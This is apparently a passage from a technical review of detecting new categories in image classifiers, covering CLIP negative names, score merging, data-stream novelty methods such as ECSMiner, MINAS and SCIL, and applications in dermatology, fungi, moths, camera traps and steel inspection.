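It is true, as objected, that a high or low score doesn't prove whether an image's category is new or known. But this objection rules out a window test only where the two sets of scores have the same distribution, as they nearly did for the striped textures.

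### Comparing images with written names

Models such as CLIP have no fixed output for each category. They turn an image and a short text into vectors of the same kind, and the user supplies the category names. If h is the image's vector and t_c the vector for name c, both of length one, the strength of the match is

a(c) = exp(h · t_c / τ)

with τ = 0.01 in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues. Dividing each a(c) by the sum over all names gives probabilities, and the largest one serves as a confidence score.

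Here, "new" means only that none of the supplied names fits the object, so the user can make electric scooters a known category without retraining by adding "electric scooter" to the names.

Many detectors use this flexibility by adding "negative" names, which stand for things outside the list. The score is the share of the total match that goes to the known names:

score = Σ_known a(c) / ( Σ_known a(c) + Σ_negative a(m) )

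Suppose a picture of a scooter has a similarity h · t of 0.25 with "pedestrian" and 0.22 with "cyclist". With only these two names, the confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.95. If the negative list includes "electric scooter", with a similarity of 0.28, the score falls to 0.05 and the detector flags the picture. If the list instead includes "washing machine", with a similarity of 0.15, the score stays above 0.999. A long list of negative names helps only if one of them matches the new object better than the known names do.

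The choice of negative names therefore largely determines what the detector can find. The influential method NegLabel takes them from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the known names. This avoids flagging known objects by mistake, but it tends to exclude the names of new categories that are similar to known ones. A later method, EOE, uses a language model to suggest objects that someone might confuse with the known ones. This works better for scooters, provided the language model includes them in its suggestions.

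Tests on new categories close to the known ones show that detection depends heavily on having the correct name. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image–text models with only the 1,000 known names, so the correct name was always missing. For one of these models, even the best of seven scores accepted 87.0% of the new images as known. The study also included detectors with negative names, but no combination of model and score accepted fewer than 51%. On small images, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* also did much worse on close categories than on remote ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it accepted 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images as known, but only 0.01% of handwritten digits.

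Using names also creates a problem that ordinary classifiers don't have. An operator who can list every likely new category has already done much of what the detector is meant to do, and an object that nobody foresaw may be missing from both the known and the negative names.

### Merging scores and testing windows

No single score is best everywhere, and an operator can't know in advance which will suit the next new category. Dadalto and colleagues responded by merging 14 of them. The scores have different scales, so the method first converts each into a p-value, the fraction of held-out known images that look at least as unfamiliar. Fisher's method, from the 1920s, then combines the p-values:

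F = −2 Σ_i ln p_i

Suppose two scores each give a scooter a p-value of 0.06, so neither would flag it at the 5% level. F is then 11.3, and if the scores were independent, only 2.4% of known images would have a value that high. But scores from the same network tend to be correlated, so the second may add little information. The method therefore estimates how much F varies across known images and adjusts for it. If the two scores always gave the same p-value, the adjusted combined p-value would be 0.06.

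On eight collections of new images, the merged score had an average AUROC of 89.8% with a ResNet-50. The best single score, based on the angle between embeddings, averaged 88.4%, compared with 83.5% for confidence and 69.6% for Mahalanobis. With a large vision transformer, Mahalanobis came first with 96.8%, followed by the merged score with 96.1%. Pretraining on some of the "new" categories may explain part of the transformer's high figures. Merging therefore helps more by avoiding a bad score than by improving on a good one. On the closest ImageNet categories, the merged score with ResNet-50 reached 75.8%, below the 78.2% of a Mahalanobis variant.

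Dadalto and colleagues then tested windows of images instead of single images. They mixed ImageNet photographs with images of new categories from another source, with the new images making up a known share between 0 and 100%. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores in each window of up to 1,000 images with those of 1,000 clean images. The table compares the AUROC for single images with the AUROC for windows of three images, which either all show new categories or are all artistic renditions of known objects. GradNorm scores an image based on the size of the adjustments that training would make to the network for that image.

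| Score | Single images, new categories | Windows of three, new categories | Windows of three, renditions of known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged (Fisher) | 93.0% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Angle between embeddings | 92.2% | 95.5% | 92.2% |
| Energy | 88.7% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.2% | 89.2% | 84.6% |
| GradNorm | 84.4% | 67.4% | 49.7% |
| Confidence | 84.1% | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 73.9% | 77.6% | 71.2% |

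Scores that worked well on single images mostly worked well on windows too. Of the 14 individual scores, the five best on single images were also the five best on windows, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. But GradNorm was slightly better than confidence on single images and far worse on windows, so an operator should test a score the way it will be used.

With only eight images, the merged score perfectly separated clean windows from those containing only new images. Detection became harder as the share of new images fell, and even the windows with three new images had a much higher share than a street where scooters make up 2% of traffic. The new photographs also came from a different source than ImageNet, so differences in style may explain some of the success. The merged score detected drawings, origami and other renditions of known objects almost as well as it detected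 new categories.

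## Stream experiments that gather unfamiliar images into a new class

A high unfamiliarity score may come from a scooter, but also from a tarpaulin blowing across the road or a pedestrian carrying a ladder. Scooter riders look alike, while odd pictures like these have little in common with one another. Since the late 2000s, data-stream researchers have used this difference to build systems that hold unfamiliar items in a buffer and declare a new class only when enough of them lie close together and far from the known classes. The operator then gets an alarm and a group of similar pictures to name.

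Most of the experiments used tables of numbers instead of images. The methods need only a distance between items, so they could run on image embeddings, but results on tables are indirect evidence of how well that would work.

### ECSMiner, step by step

The best-known early system is ECSMiner, which Masud and colleagues published in its final form in 2011. It works with classifiers such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules, and assumes that every item's true label arrives after a delay.

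1. Divide the labelled data into chunks of 2,000 items, train a classifier on each chunk, and keep the six best classifiers.
2. Group each chunk into 50 clusters. For each cluster, store the centre and the distance from there to the farthest item. The resulting spheres form the classifier's boundary.
3. When a new item arrives, check it against all six boundaries. If it falls inside any of them, label it by majority vote. If it falls outside all six, put it in the buffer.
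4. Once the buffer holds more than q items, measure the cohesion of each one, as described below. Repeat this at most once every q arrivals.
5. Declare a new class if more than q items have positive cohesion according to every classifier.
6. If an item has waited for 400 arrivals without joining a new class, give it a known label.
7. When the true labels arrive, 1,000 items late, use them to train a classifier on the next chunk and drop the least accurate of the seven.

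The cohesion measure compares two distances. For an item x, let D_buffer be its average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer. Let D_known be its average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class. Then

cohesion(x) = (D_known − D_buffer) / max(D_known, D_buffer)

The value lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when x is closer to other unfamiliar items than to any known class. ECSMiner approximates these distances using cluster centres to save time.

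In a simple example, embeddings have two entries and q = 2. The training data contain two pedestrians, at (1, 4) and (1, 5), and two cyclists, at (5, 1) and (5, 2). The buffer contains three scooters and a tarpaulin.

| Picture | Embedding | D_buffer | D_known | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter A | (1, 9) | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| Scooter B | (1, 10) | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.78 |
| Scooter C | (2, 9) | 1.2 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
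| Tarpaulin | (6, 4) | 6.7 | 2.7 | −0.60 |

ECSMiner declares a new class because the number of items with positive cohesion, three, is greater than q. The tarpaulin is not one of the three because it is closer to the cyclists than to the scooters.

Masud and colleagues tested ECSMiner on two synthetic streams and two real datasets, of 490,000 network connections and 581,000 forest plots. None of the data were images. They compared it with OLINDDA, an earlier method by Spinosa and colleagues, which they ran with either one model per known class or a single model for all known classes. In the table below, the classifiers are decision trees, and each cell gives the percentage of new items missed, followed by the percentage of known items wrongly called new.

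| Data | ECSMiner | OLINDDA, one model per class | OLINDDA, single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, drift only | – / 0.0 | – / 2.4 | – / 1.1 |
| Synthetic, drift and new classes | 0.0 / 0.02 | 26.5 / 1.6 | 96.2 / 0.1 |
| Network connections | 1.0 / 0.9 | 13.2 / 4.3 | 96.9 / 0.03 |
| Forest plots | 0.2 / 3.0 | 30.7 / 1.1 | 70.1 / 0.2 |

OLINDDA did badly partly because it encloses known data in a single sphere and requires a new class to be at least as dense as the known data. It also added each new class it found to its single model of normal data, which became too broad to exclude the next one.

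ECSMiner missed only 15 of the 12,226 new-class plots among the first 100,000 forest plots, but new classes were common in these streams. If they made up only 1% of items, wrongly flagging 3% of known items as new would put about three known items in the new class for every real one. The delayed labels also helped ECSMiner a great deal, and as with calibration monitoring, the people supplying them would notice a new class such as scooters without a detector.

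### Doing without labels: MINAS and random trees

De Faria, Carvalho and Gama (2015) presented MINAS as a remedy for this dependence. It needs labels only for its initial training. It replaces the six classifiers with a single set of small clusters, several for each known class. For each cluster, it stores the number of items, their sum, the sum of their squares and the time of the latest arrival. MINAS can calculate the cluster's centre and radius from these values, which it can update without keeping the items.

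Items outside every cluster go into a short-term memory. When the memory holds enough of them, MINAS groups them into new clusters and discards any that are too small or too loose. It then measures the distance from each remaining cluster to the nearest existing one. If the distance is short, it treats the cluster as an extension of a known class. Otherwise, it treats the cluster as a new pattern. In both cases, MINAS adds the cluster to the model and uses it to label later items.

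The cut-off between "short" and "long" therefore determines whether the scooters become a new pattern. The centre of the three scooters is 4.8 units from the centre of the pedestrians, so they become a new pattern with a cut-off of 3. With a cut-off of 5, MINAS treats them as an unusual sort of pedestrian and labels every later scooter "pedestrian". MINAS calculates the cut-off from the data, but no calculation on unlabelled data can establish whether people would consider the scooters a separate category.

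*Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (Mu, Ting and Zhou, 2016) presents SENCForest, whose trees split the data at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual item tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through a tree marks a sparsely populated region. Known classes have unusual members too, so SENCForest draws a ball around the training items in each such region. It treats a later item in the region as an unusual member of a known class if it falls inside the ball, and as a candidate for a new class if it falls outside. The same trees also classify items, because each region stores the labels of its training items.

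When the buffer of candidates is full, SENCForest extends its trees to cover the new class. It needs no labels after training and can discard the training data. But it doesn't check whether the candidates resemble one another. If 0.5% of ordinary street pictures fell outside the balls, a buffer of 300 would fill after 60,000 pictures, or six days of street traffic, without containing any scooters. SENCForest would then treat ladders, tarpaulins and badly cropped pedestrians as one new class.

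### Unlabelled, drifting and imbalanced streams

*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) introduces SCIL, which is designed to handle drift, missing labels and rare classes together. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each item, and a second network predicts a label from the compressed version. If the autoencoder rebuilds an item worse than any recent item with the same label, SCIL puts it in a queue for new classes. Once the queue holds 30 items, SCIL treats them as a new class and trains a new model that includes it. SCIL also retrains on its own predictions every 2,000 items to follow gradual changes in the known classes.

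Of the nine datasets in the experiments, three are synthetic, five are tables of sensor, network or map data, and only MNIST consists of images. The MNIST stream, whose abrupt change of digits was described earlier, has 10,000 images, most of them zeros. The model starts with two digits, and the other eight appear later. The scores below are overall accuracy and G-mean, the geometric mean of the proportions of each class that the model classifies correctly. G-mean is zero if the model gets every example of any one class wrong.

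| Method on MNIST | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|
| SCIL | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| SCIL without incremental learning | 0.969 | 0.209 |
| Isolation forest with distance rule | 0.688 | 0.954 |
| KNNENS (nearest neighbours) | 0.705 | 0.915 |
| MINAS | 0.944 | 0.760 |

Accuracy can mislead here because zeros dominate the stream. In the first two rows, learning the new digits raised accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point but more than quadrupled the G-mean. The isolation forest handled the rare digits best but made mistakes on nearly a third of the stream. SCIL was the only method that did well on both measures here, and it had the highest G-mean on six of the nine datasets. Neither measure shows how many images passed before SCIL declared a new class, or how many classes it declared by mistake.

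SCIL risks declaring mistaken classes because, like SENCForest, it doesn't test whether the unfamiliar images resemble one another. Its cut-off is the worst rebuilding error among the last 1,000 items of the majority class, or among the last 30 of a rarer class. If nothing has changed, the next item exceeds the worst of n earlier ones with a probability of 1/(n + 1). In a day's traffic of 9,000 pedestrians and 1,000 other known road users, about 9 pedestrians and 32 others would exceed their cut-offs, enough to fill the queue of 30 in less than a day. This estimate assumes the autoencoder rebuilds new pictures as well as those it trained on, but it probably does slightly worse. The digit stream is too short to show how often SCIL would declare mistaken classes.

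Known items also contaminate queues that contain a real new class. After 4,000 images of the MNIST stream, misclassified zeros had entered the class for the digit 2, so twos appeared to surround the zeros. To reduce this contamination, SCIL keeps only the items nearest the centre of each rare class when it trains a new model. This reduced the average distance from the twos to their centre from 6.72 to 5.65 and improved later classification. The cleaning doesn't prevent a false declaration because it happens after the queue has filled.

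### New classes at a share of 5%

In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, Komorniczak (2026) tested new classes that made up a much smaller share of the stream than in the early papers. The study used 1,950 streams of synthetic tabular data with 50 numerical features, and Komorniczak left images to future work. Each stream had 40,000 items in 200 chunks and began with two known classes. New classes made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the items in the 1,800 streams used to test whether a detector detected a change. They made up 20% in the other 150, which were used to test whether it could identify the new items.

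The OWADD method represents each item by the error an autoencoder makes in reconstructing it. To detect a change, it draws 30 errors from the current chunk and 30 from a stored reference, and uses a t-test to check whether the current errors are higher. It repeats this 15 times and raises an alarm if at least five of the tests are significant. It then retrains the autoencoder. OWADD also keeps an unchanged copy of the autoencoder from after the first chunk, and marks an item as unknown if this copy's error on it rarely occurred in that chunk.

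At a share of 5%, a sample of 30 contains an average of 1.5 new items, and about one sample in five contains none. This helps explain why new classes were harder for all the detectors to detect at low shares, and harder to detect than changes in the known classes. Detection also depended on how far apart the classes were. In streams with seven new classes, the average distance from a change to OWADD's nearest alarm was 11.8 chunks (about 2,400 items) when the classes were close together and 3.7 chunks (about 740 items) when they were far apart. These averages combine all four shares, and they understate the delay because the nearest alarm may have come before the change.

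The next table gives results for detecting new items in streams with nine new classes. "Close" and "far" are the smallest and largest separations Komorniczak tested. Each cell gives the percentage of new items marked as unknown, followed by the percentage of known items wrongly marked as unknown.

| Method | Classes close together | Classes far apart |
|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 41.3 / 16.9 | 94.6 / 14.8 |
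| ECSMiner | 51.1 / 26.5 | 99.6 / 34.3 |
| MINAS | 4.8 / 2.1 | 87.1 / 2.0 |
| Confidence below 0.9 | 47.1 / 30.2 | 53.8 / 4.2 |

MINAS was excellent on distant classes but almost useless on close ones. ECSMiner wrongly marked a third of the known items as new, far more than in its original experiments, but here it never received the delayed labels it was designed to use. OWADD had the best average rank when Komorniczak weighted both kinds of error equally, but that weighting doesn't suit a rare class. If new items made up 5% of the stream and the rates for distant classes stayed the same, only a quarter of the items OWADD marked would be new, compared with 70% for MINAS.

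OWADD also can't group the images it marks. It saves memory by storing errors instead of images, but two images with the same error may look nothing alike. An operator would have to keep the marked images and cluster them separately to find out whether they show scooters or a mix of unrelated things.

### When a known class changes or comes back

Pedestrians in the snow may look unfamiliar, but they also look like one another, unlike tarpaulins, so they pass the cohesion test. They may still lie closer to the old pedestrians than a new category would, which is the only remaining clue that they are not a new category, but a large change in appearance removes it.

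The drift-only stream in ECSMiner's results is weak evidence that the method can avoid this error. Masud and colleagues drew every item at random from the same range and moved only the line that divided the two labels, so the drift produced no unfamiliar items for the method to mistake for a new class. The other synthetic stream is more relevant because the averages of the known classes also moved. ECSMiner wrongly classified only 0.02% of known items as new on that stream, although it kept receiving delayed labels that reflected where the known classes had moved.

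Drift hurt performance much more when labels were unavailable. In two of the streams used to test SCIL, the G-mean of several rival methods fell to zero after the first drift because they assigned changed items from the majority class to rare classes. SCIL recovered by retraining on its own predictions. This works only while most of those predictions are right, so it suits gradual or mild changes best.

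Komorniczak's study treats drift and new classes together when it tests alarms, but its 150 recognition streams contain no drift in the known classes. They therefore don't test whether OWADD would wrongly label pedestrians in the snow as something new. It probably would, because the copy that marks unknown items keeps its original definition of normal until someone confirms a new class and updates the copy.

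A known class can also disappear for a long time and return, as ice-cream vans do every spring. Masud, Al-Khateeb and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting recurring and novel classes in concept-drifting data streams*, pointed out that existing methods wrongly labelled such a class as new. ECSMiner can make this error because it keeps only six classifiers, and the last one trained on the vans may have been discarded by winter. MINAS moves clusters that have been inactive for a while into a separate memory, which it can search for a match before declaring a class new.

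### New classes that merge, and classes too rare to notice

Because cohesion is relative, two new categories can easily merge. Suppose a horse-drawn carriage at (4, 14) joins the three scooters in the worked example. Its average distance is 5.2 to the two nearest scooters and 10.0 to the pedestrians, so its cohesion is 0.48. It counts towards the new class even though it is five times as far from the scooters as they are from one another.

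De Faria and colleagues criticised earlier methods, including ECSMiner, because when items from two new classes arrive interleaved, those methods label them all as novel without separating them. MINAS can separate them because each cluster in its memory becomes its own pattern. However, this may also split one category into several, such as scooters seen from the front and scooters seen from the side.

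Neither 2026 study measures how often new classes merge. Komorniczak's recognition test only distinguishes known classes from unknown ones, so merging all the new classes does not lower a method's score. SCIL's setup introduces new classes one after another, and its single queue would mix two that arrived at the same time.

A rare class may never fill the buffer. Masud and colleagues note that ECSMiner misses a class with fewer than q items in a chunk. They used q = 50 with chunks of 2,000, so a class must make up at least 2.5% of a chunk to be detected. If only 60% of scooters fall outside the boundaries, the minimum rises to about 4.2%. In their tests on the forest data, raising q first reduced false declarations and then caused the method to miss new classes. They recommend values from 20 to 100, but even q = 20 requires a share of 1% in chunks of 2,000.

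SCIL's pseudocode contains no rule for discarding old items from the new-class queue, so images of a rare class can accumulate there indefinitely. In the street example, though, known road users add about 41 items a day, while scooters at a share of 0.2% would add at most 20. Two-thirds of the resulting "class" would be known road users.

### A change inside a known class

Buffers collect only images that fall outside the known classes. For a classifier with the broad label "rider", electric scooters are a new subclass, and images of them may fall inside that class's boundary and never reach the buffer. Finding them requires comparing later images with earlier ones rather than comparing each image with the known classes.

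Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, developed such a method. It takes a window of images from before a change and one from after it, and ranks the images by how strongly they are affected:

1. Draw a random sample from both windows together, with replacement. This leaves out more than a third of the images.
2. Train a classifier on the sample to predict whether an image came from the earlier or the later window.
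3. Apply it to the images left out. An ordinary pedestrian could come from either window, but a scooter looks "later".
4. For each of these images and each window, calculate what fraction of the left-out images from that window fit it no better than this one does, counting the image itself. Keep the smaller of the two fractions as a p-value.
5. Repeat with new samples and take the median p-value for each image.

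Suppose 39 held-out images come from the earlier window, and all of them fit that window better than a scooter picture does. The p-value is then (1 + 0) / (1 + 39) = 0.025, which is evidence that the picture doesn't belong to the window. Older methods divide the images into groups and test each group separately, which leaves few images per test, while the conformal method uses all the held-out images for every p-value.

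All three experiments used image streams. Two were established benchmarks, built from Fashion-MNIST and from NINCO, a collection of objects outside the ImageNet categories. Each window held 60 images, and 10 of the 120 images in the two windows belonged to a class that appeared only before or only after the change. With a small neural network as the classifier, the conformal method outperformed all the other methods on both streams, and Hinder and colleagues consider these benchmarks essentially solved. With decision trees, it did comparatively poorly on Fashion-MNIST.

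Hinder and colleagues built the third stream, Fish-Head, to be harder. It uses ten ImageNet categories, including the tench, a freshwater fish. Every tench faces left in one window and right in the other. The label "tench" is correct throughout, and the other nine categories don't change. No method did better than chance with small windows, so they had to use 250 images per window, with 98 tench among the 500 images in total.

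Decision trees now gave the best results, and the neural network did worse than an older method based on trees. With 5,000 random samples, the conformal method with trees reached a median AUROC of about 90% for separating the tench from everything else. The main comparison used only 100 samples to save time, and the score was still rising at that size. A straight boundary could separate left-facing, right-facing and unaffected images in the embeddings, so the difficulty was learning that boundary from so few examples.

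This is the clearest evidence here that a change within a known class can go unnoticed, but it is a limited model for scooters. Tench made up a fifth of the images, and all the tench images changed at once. A new kind of rider would start at a much lower share and appear alongside the old kinds without replacing them. The method also needs another detector to determine where to divide the stream.

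Small windows also limit how small the p-values can be. With 60 images per window, a random sample leaves out about 22, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/23, or about 0.043. The method can still rank images for a person to review, as the selection step after a confidence alarm does, but it can hardly flag any single image with much certainty. A high rank also doesn't distinguish a new category, such as an electric scooter, from a known one that has changed, such as a tench that now faces right.

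## Evidence from medicine, wildlife surveys and factories

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the new category and when it would appear. Clinics, nature surveys and factories encounter unlisted categories at unplanned times, and several groups have tested classifiers on images from these places. Nearly all of these tests replay stored images that experts had already labelled, so they measure how classifiers treat real new categories but not how soon an operator would have received a warning.

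### Skin conditions missing from the list

In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a contest whose test images included diagnoses missing from the training images. Entrants received 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona, all taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that suppresses reflections from the skin. These images covered eight diagnoses, three of them cancers. The 8,238 test images also included scars, infections, benign growths, normal variations of the skin and inflammatory diseases such as eczema. Entrants had to put these in a ninth category, for which they had no examples. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports 2,047 images in this category, about a quarter of the test set. Some of the test images came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had supplied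 no training images.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors established the labels by examining tissue from every malignant or biopsied lesion. For the rest, they relied on repeated imaging, confocal microscopy or the unanimous opinion of at least three experts. The table shows the paper's average results for how the 25 best competing algorithms labelled the unlisted conditions.

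| Label given | Share of unlisted images |
|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 32.4% |
| Melanoma | 7.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 6.9% |
| Actinic keratosis, which can develop into cancer | 15% |
| One of four benign diagnoses | 27% |
| None of the eight | 11% |

The algorithms therefore classified 47% of these images as malignant. They identified 11% as unlisted, the same share as random guessing among nine answers would. The algorithm with the best overall score identified only 1.6%, even though its developers had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts for this purpose.

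If doctors had ordered a biopsy whenever an algorithm labelled an image as cancer, they would have ordered about 960 for the 2,047 images, mostly for harmless conditions. Some lesions appear in several images, so the number of patients would be smaller. Scars had the highest error rate, with 57% labelled as cancer, mostly as basal cell carcinoma, which is also pink. The contest couldn't measure the more dangerous mistake of calling an unlisted cancer benign, because none of its five groups of unlisted conditions is a cancer.

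Eighteen dermatologists also classified images from the test set. They had practised only on the eight listed diagnoses, but they recognised 26% of the unlisted conditions, compared with an average of 6% for the algorithms. The algorithms did better than the dermatologists on most of the listed diagnoses.

The contest's scoring gave entrants little reason to work on the problem. It averaged accuracy over the categories, so the unlisted conditions made up a quarter of the images but counted for only one-ninth of the score. On the Barcelona images, including the unlisted conditions lowered the median score from 49% to 42%. A zero on the ninth category would by itself lower an average of 49% on the other eight to 44%. The gap between the Barcelona images and the easier Vienna images, where the median was 68%, was much larger than this drop.

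Some follow-up studies have avoided the ninth category. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) held out the two rarest listed diagnoses instead, because the test set was not public at the time. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* uses the official test set but drops the 2,047 images of unlisted diagnoses, because its method was designed for eight diagnoses. A clinic can't drop such images because it doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

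### Mushrooms that nobody had photographed for training

FungiCLEF is a yearly contest in identifying fungi from photographs supplied by the public. Its organisers took the idea of including unknown species from a wider family of contests. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) describes an early one, with 1,000 known plant species and more than 110,000 images.

Picek, Šulc and Matas report in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* that 649 of the contest's 1,398 test species had no pictures in the training set and so counted as unknown. The training set had 295,938 photographs of 1,604 species, all from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a website where people report their finds and experts check them. The Atlas also runs a live identification service that gives users a list of likely species to compare with reference photographs, but the contest used stored observations.

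The best entry misidentified 24% of observations, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. These figures combine known and unknown species, and the organisers published no separate score for the unknown ones. Nearly half of the species were unknown, but they may have made up a much smaller share of the observations, because species missing from such a large collection are probably rare.

FungiCLEF is unusual in assigning penalties to errors, with 100 points for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 point for calling an edible one poisonous. The lowest average penalty was 0.072 points per observation, which allows for at most 7 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 observations. The same average could equally mean no dangerous mistakes and 720 needless warnings. The team that achieved it did poorly at naming species, with an error of 38% in its best entry. The overall winner avoided naming an edible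 species whenever there was a substantial chance that the mushroom was poisonous.

The cost formula groups everything not marked as poisonous with edible mushrooms. Read literally, that includes the answer "unknown", so a system that gave this answer for a new poisonous species would lose 100 points, even though the answer would be safe for a forager who eats only mushrooms with a confirmed name.

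The 2025 contest moved on to rare species with fewer than five training examples, which are hard to identify but not new to the classifier. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) still includes a task with unknown species, using some 350,000 observations gathered over twenty years. DNA sequencing confirmed the species in one of its test sets, which matters because even experts can confuse similar fungi.

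### Deep-sea animals

FathomNet, a public database of labelled underwater images, held a contest in 2023 on deep-sea animals outside the training range. An arXiv search found no analysis of its results. *GHiML* (2026) describes the 2025 contest, which had 9,305 images with 24,487 marked regions and a test set chosen to differ from the training data. The organisers balanced the categories, so the data don't reproduce the rarity that makes new species hard to find on a real dive. *GHiML* uses the test set to measure how well models classify unfamiliar images, not how well they flag new species.

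A 2026 marine contest that used FathomNet images illustrates how hard it is to prepare for unfamiliar data. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) reports that results on the training images did not reliably predict results on the hidden test images. The paper built a substitute test from public images whose web addresses followed the same pattern as those of the hidden ones, and removed every label outside the contest's 32 broad categories. The images could still show animals that nobody had labelled, and if a detector flagged one as new, the test would wrongly count it as a mistake.

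### Moths from Panama

Moth surveys are a good test because they are almost certain to encounter new species. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, note that more than 80% of insect species have never been described. Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring*, describe software already in use on three continents that finds insects in camera-trap images, separates out the moths, identifies their species and tracks individuals. No stage of the software flags a moth species that is missing from its species list.

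On Barro Colorado Island in Panama, Chen and colleagues collected 197 images of 133 moth species that were not among the 636 Central American species in their training set. They judged that 59 were probably unknown to science, because their DNA differed by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database. They also built larger tests with simulated new species, partly by leaving 1,724 described species from in and around the region out of training. Among the 38 detection methods they compared, plain confidence and scores derived from it still performed well.

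*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on both the simulated species and the Panama images. The table adds AUPR, roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. FDBD scores an image by its distance from the boundaries between labels. "Extended" adds labels for 4,000 more moth species during training.

| Method | Simulated new species, AUROC | Panama images, AUROC | Panama images, AUPR |
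|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 88.0% | 90.9% | 5.9% |
| FDBD | 92.7% | 94.4% | 19.0% |
| Extended | 95.0% | 95.5% | 34.4% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 96.1% | 38.8% |

An AUPR of 38.8% means that, averaged over thresholds, most flags were wrong, even though the AUROC was 96.1%. This is probably because new images were rare, making up only 1.1% of the total if the known images were the 18,163 in the standard test set. AUPR also separates the methods much more clearly. CUBE is only 1.7 points ahead of FDBD on AUROC, but its AUPR is twice as high, so an entomologist checking its flags would waste far less time.

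CUBE gives each known species its own "exit", an output that competes with the species' ordinary raw score. If z is the raw score for a species and e the score for its exit, the probability that the image shows an unlisted lookalike is

exp(e) / (exp(z) + exp(e))

With z = 6 and e = 4 this probability is 0.12, and with e = 7 it is 0.73. The method trains the exits on images of the same kind of additional species that "Extended" uses, matching each one to the known species it most resembles. Training on these additional species produced most of the improvement. The approach suits moths because photographs of related species are plentiful.

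Methods scored similarly on simulated and real new species, which is encouraging for laboratory tests. For all 12 methods that Tan and colleagues compared, the AUROC on the Panama images was within 5.3 points of the AUROC on the simulated species. The simulation used described species from the same region, which are much closer to the real problem than textures or house numbers. The Panama test set is small, though, with an average of 1.5 images per species.

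The task has been hard for general-purpose models. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of insects that a field team took at light traps in Central and South America. Experts selected 100 species that seemed rare or undescribed, shown in 237 images, and added 200 images of 100 well-documented species. A species counts as "novel" here if a model was almost certainly trained on few or no labelled pictures of it, even if it already has a scientific name.

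The researchers asked 12 models that accept both images and text to name each insect, or to answer "unknown" when unsure. Depending on the model, they correctly declined to name the insect in 55% to 88% of the novel images. The high figures are misleading because the three models tied for the top score of 87.8% answered "unknown" to nearly everything, offering a species name for at most 5% of the well-documented insects. GPT-4.1 had the best balance, with 61% on known insects and 55% on novel ones. Its average was 58%, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored the pictures. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

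### Camera traps that learn new animals

Wildlife cameras that run unattended for months produce data closer to a real stream. Most software for them recognizes only a fixed list of species. SpeciesNet was trained on more than 60 million images to recognize about 2,000 species, but *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) points out that it can't identify a species outside its training data.

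In *Scout*, Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026) built a system that adds new species as they appear. They tested it by replaying, in chronological order, images from 30 camera locations in the Serengeti, Nkhotakota and New Hampshire. The system began with the ten most common species in each region and treated every other species as new.

1. A small network on the camera classifies each image and also estimates whether the animal is outside its current list.
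2. If that estimate is 0.5 or more, the camera sends the image to GPT-5, a large model from OpenAI, which names the species.
3. If the species is new, the system downloads public photographs of it, cuts out the animal and pastes it into empty scenes from the same camera.
4. It retrains the small network on these composite pictures and sends the update to the camera.

Scout named 54% to 59% of images of new species correctly, depending on the region. Six comparison systems with fixed species lists scored zero. Sending every image to GPT-5 raised the figure to between 57% and 65%, but used far more of the camera's energy.

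A false alarm in step 2 wastes only a little energy. A miss is worse, because the network gives the animal a known label and never learns the new species. In New Hampshire, the species that Scout discovered appeared 20 times on average, compared with 3 times for those it missed. The system therefore tends to miss the rare animals that ecologists often care about most.

Rastikerdar and colleagues measured energy use on real hardware but did not deploy the system in the field, so their results don't account for lost connections or broken equipment.

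### Steel defects that pass as good

In a factory, a new kind of defect is most harmful when the classifier labels it "non-defective", because the part then leaves the plant. Banf and Steinhagen (2022), in *Supervising The Supervisor*, designed a monitor for this case at a German company. It uses an isolation forest, which, like SENCForest, treats an item as unusual if random splits isolate it quickly. The monitor learns from the embeddings of non-defective training images. It then flags any part that the classifier passes if the part's score is more than 3.5 median absolute deviations from the median.

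The test was a simulation on public images of hot-rolled steel. The first collection has six types of defect and no images of defect-free steel, so Banf and Steinhagen had to relabel one type of defect as "non-defective". They trained the classifier to tell it from a second type and then showed it the other four. Across five of these pairings, the classifier classified between 36% and 82% of the new defects as non-defective, even though its accuracy on the two known types was at least 99%. The monitor flagged an average of 95% of these misclassified defects. For a second collection, Banf and Steinhagen report in *Who supervises the supervisor?* (2022) that the monitor flagged an average of 82%, with a range from 49% to 99%.

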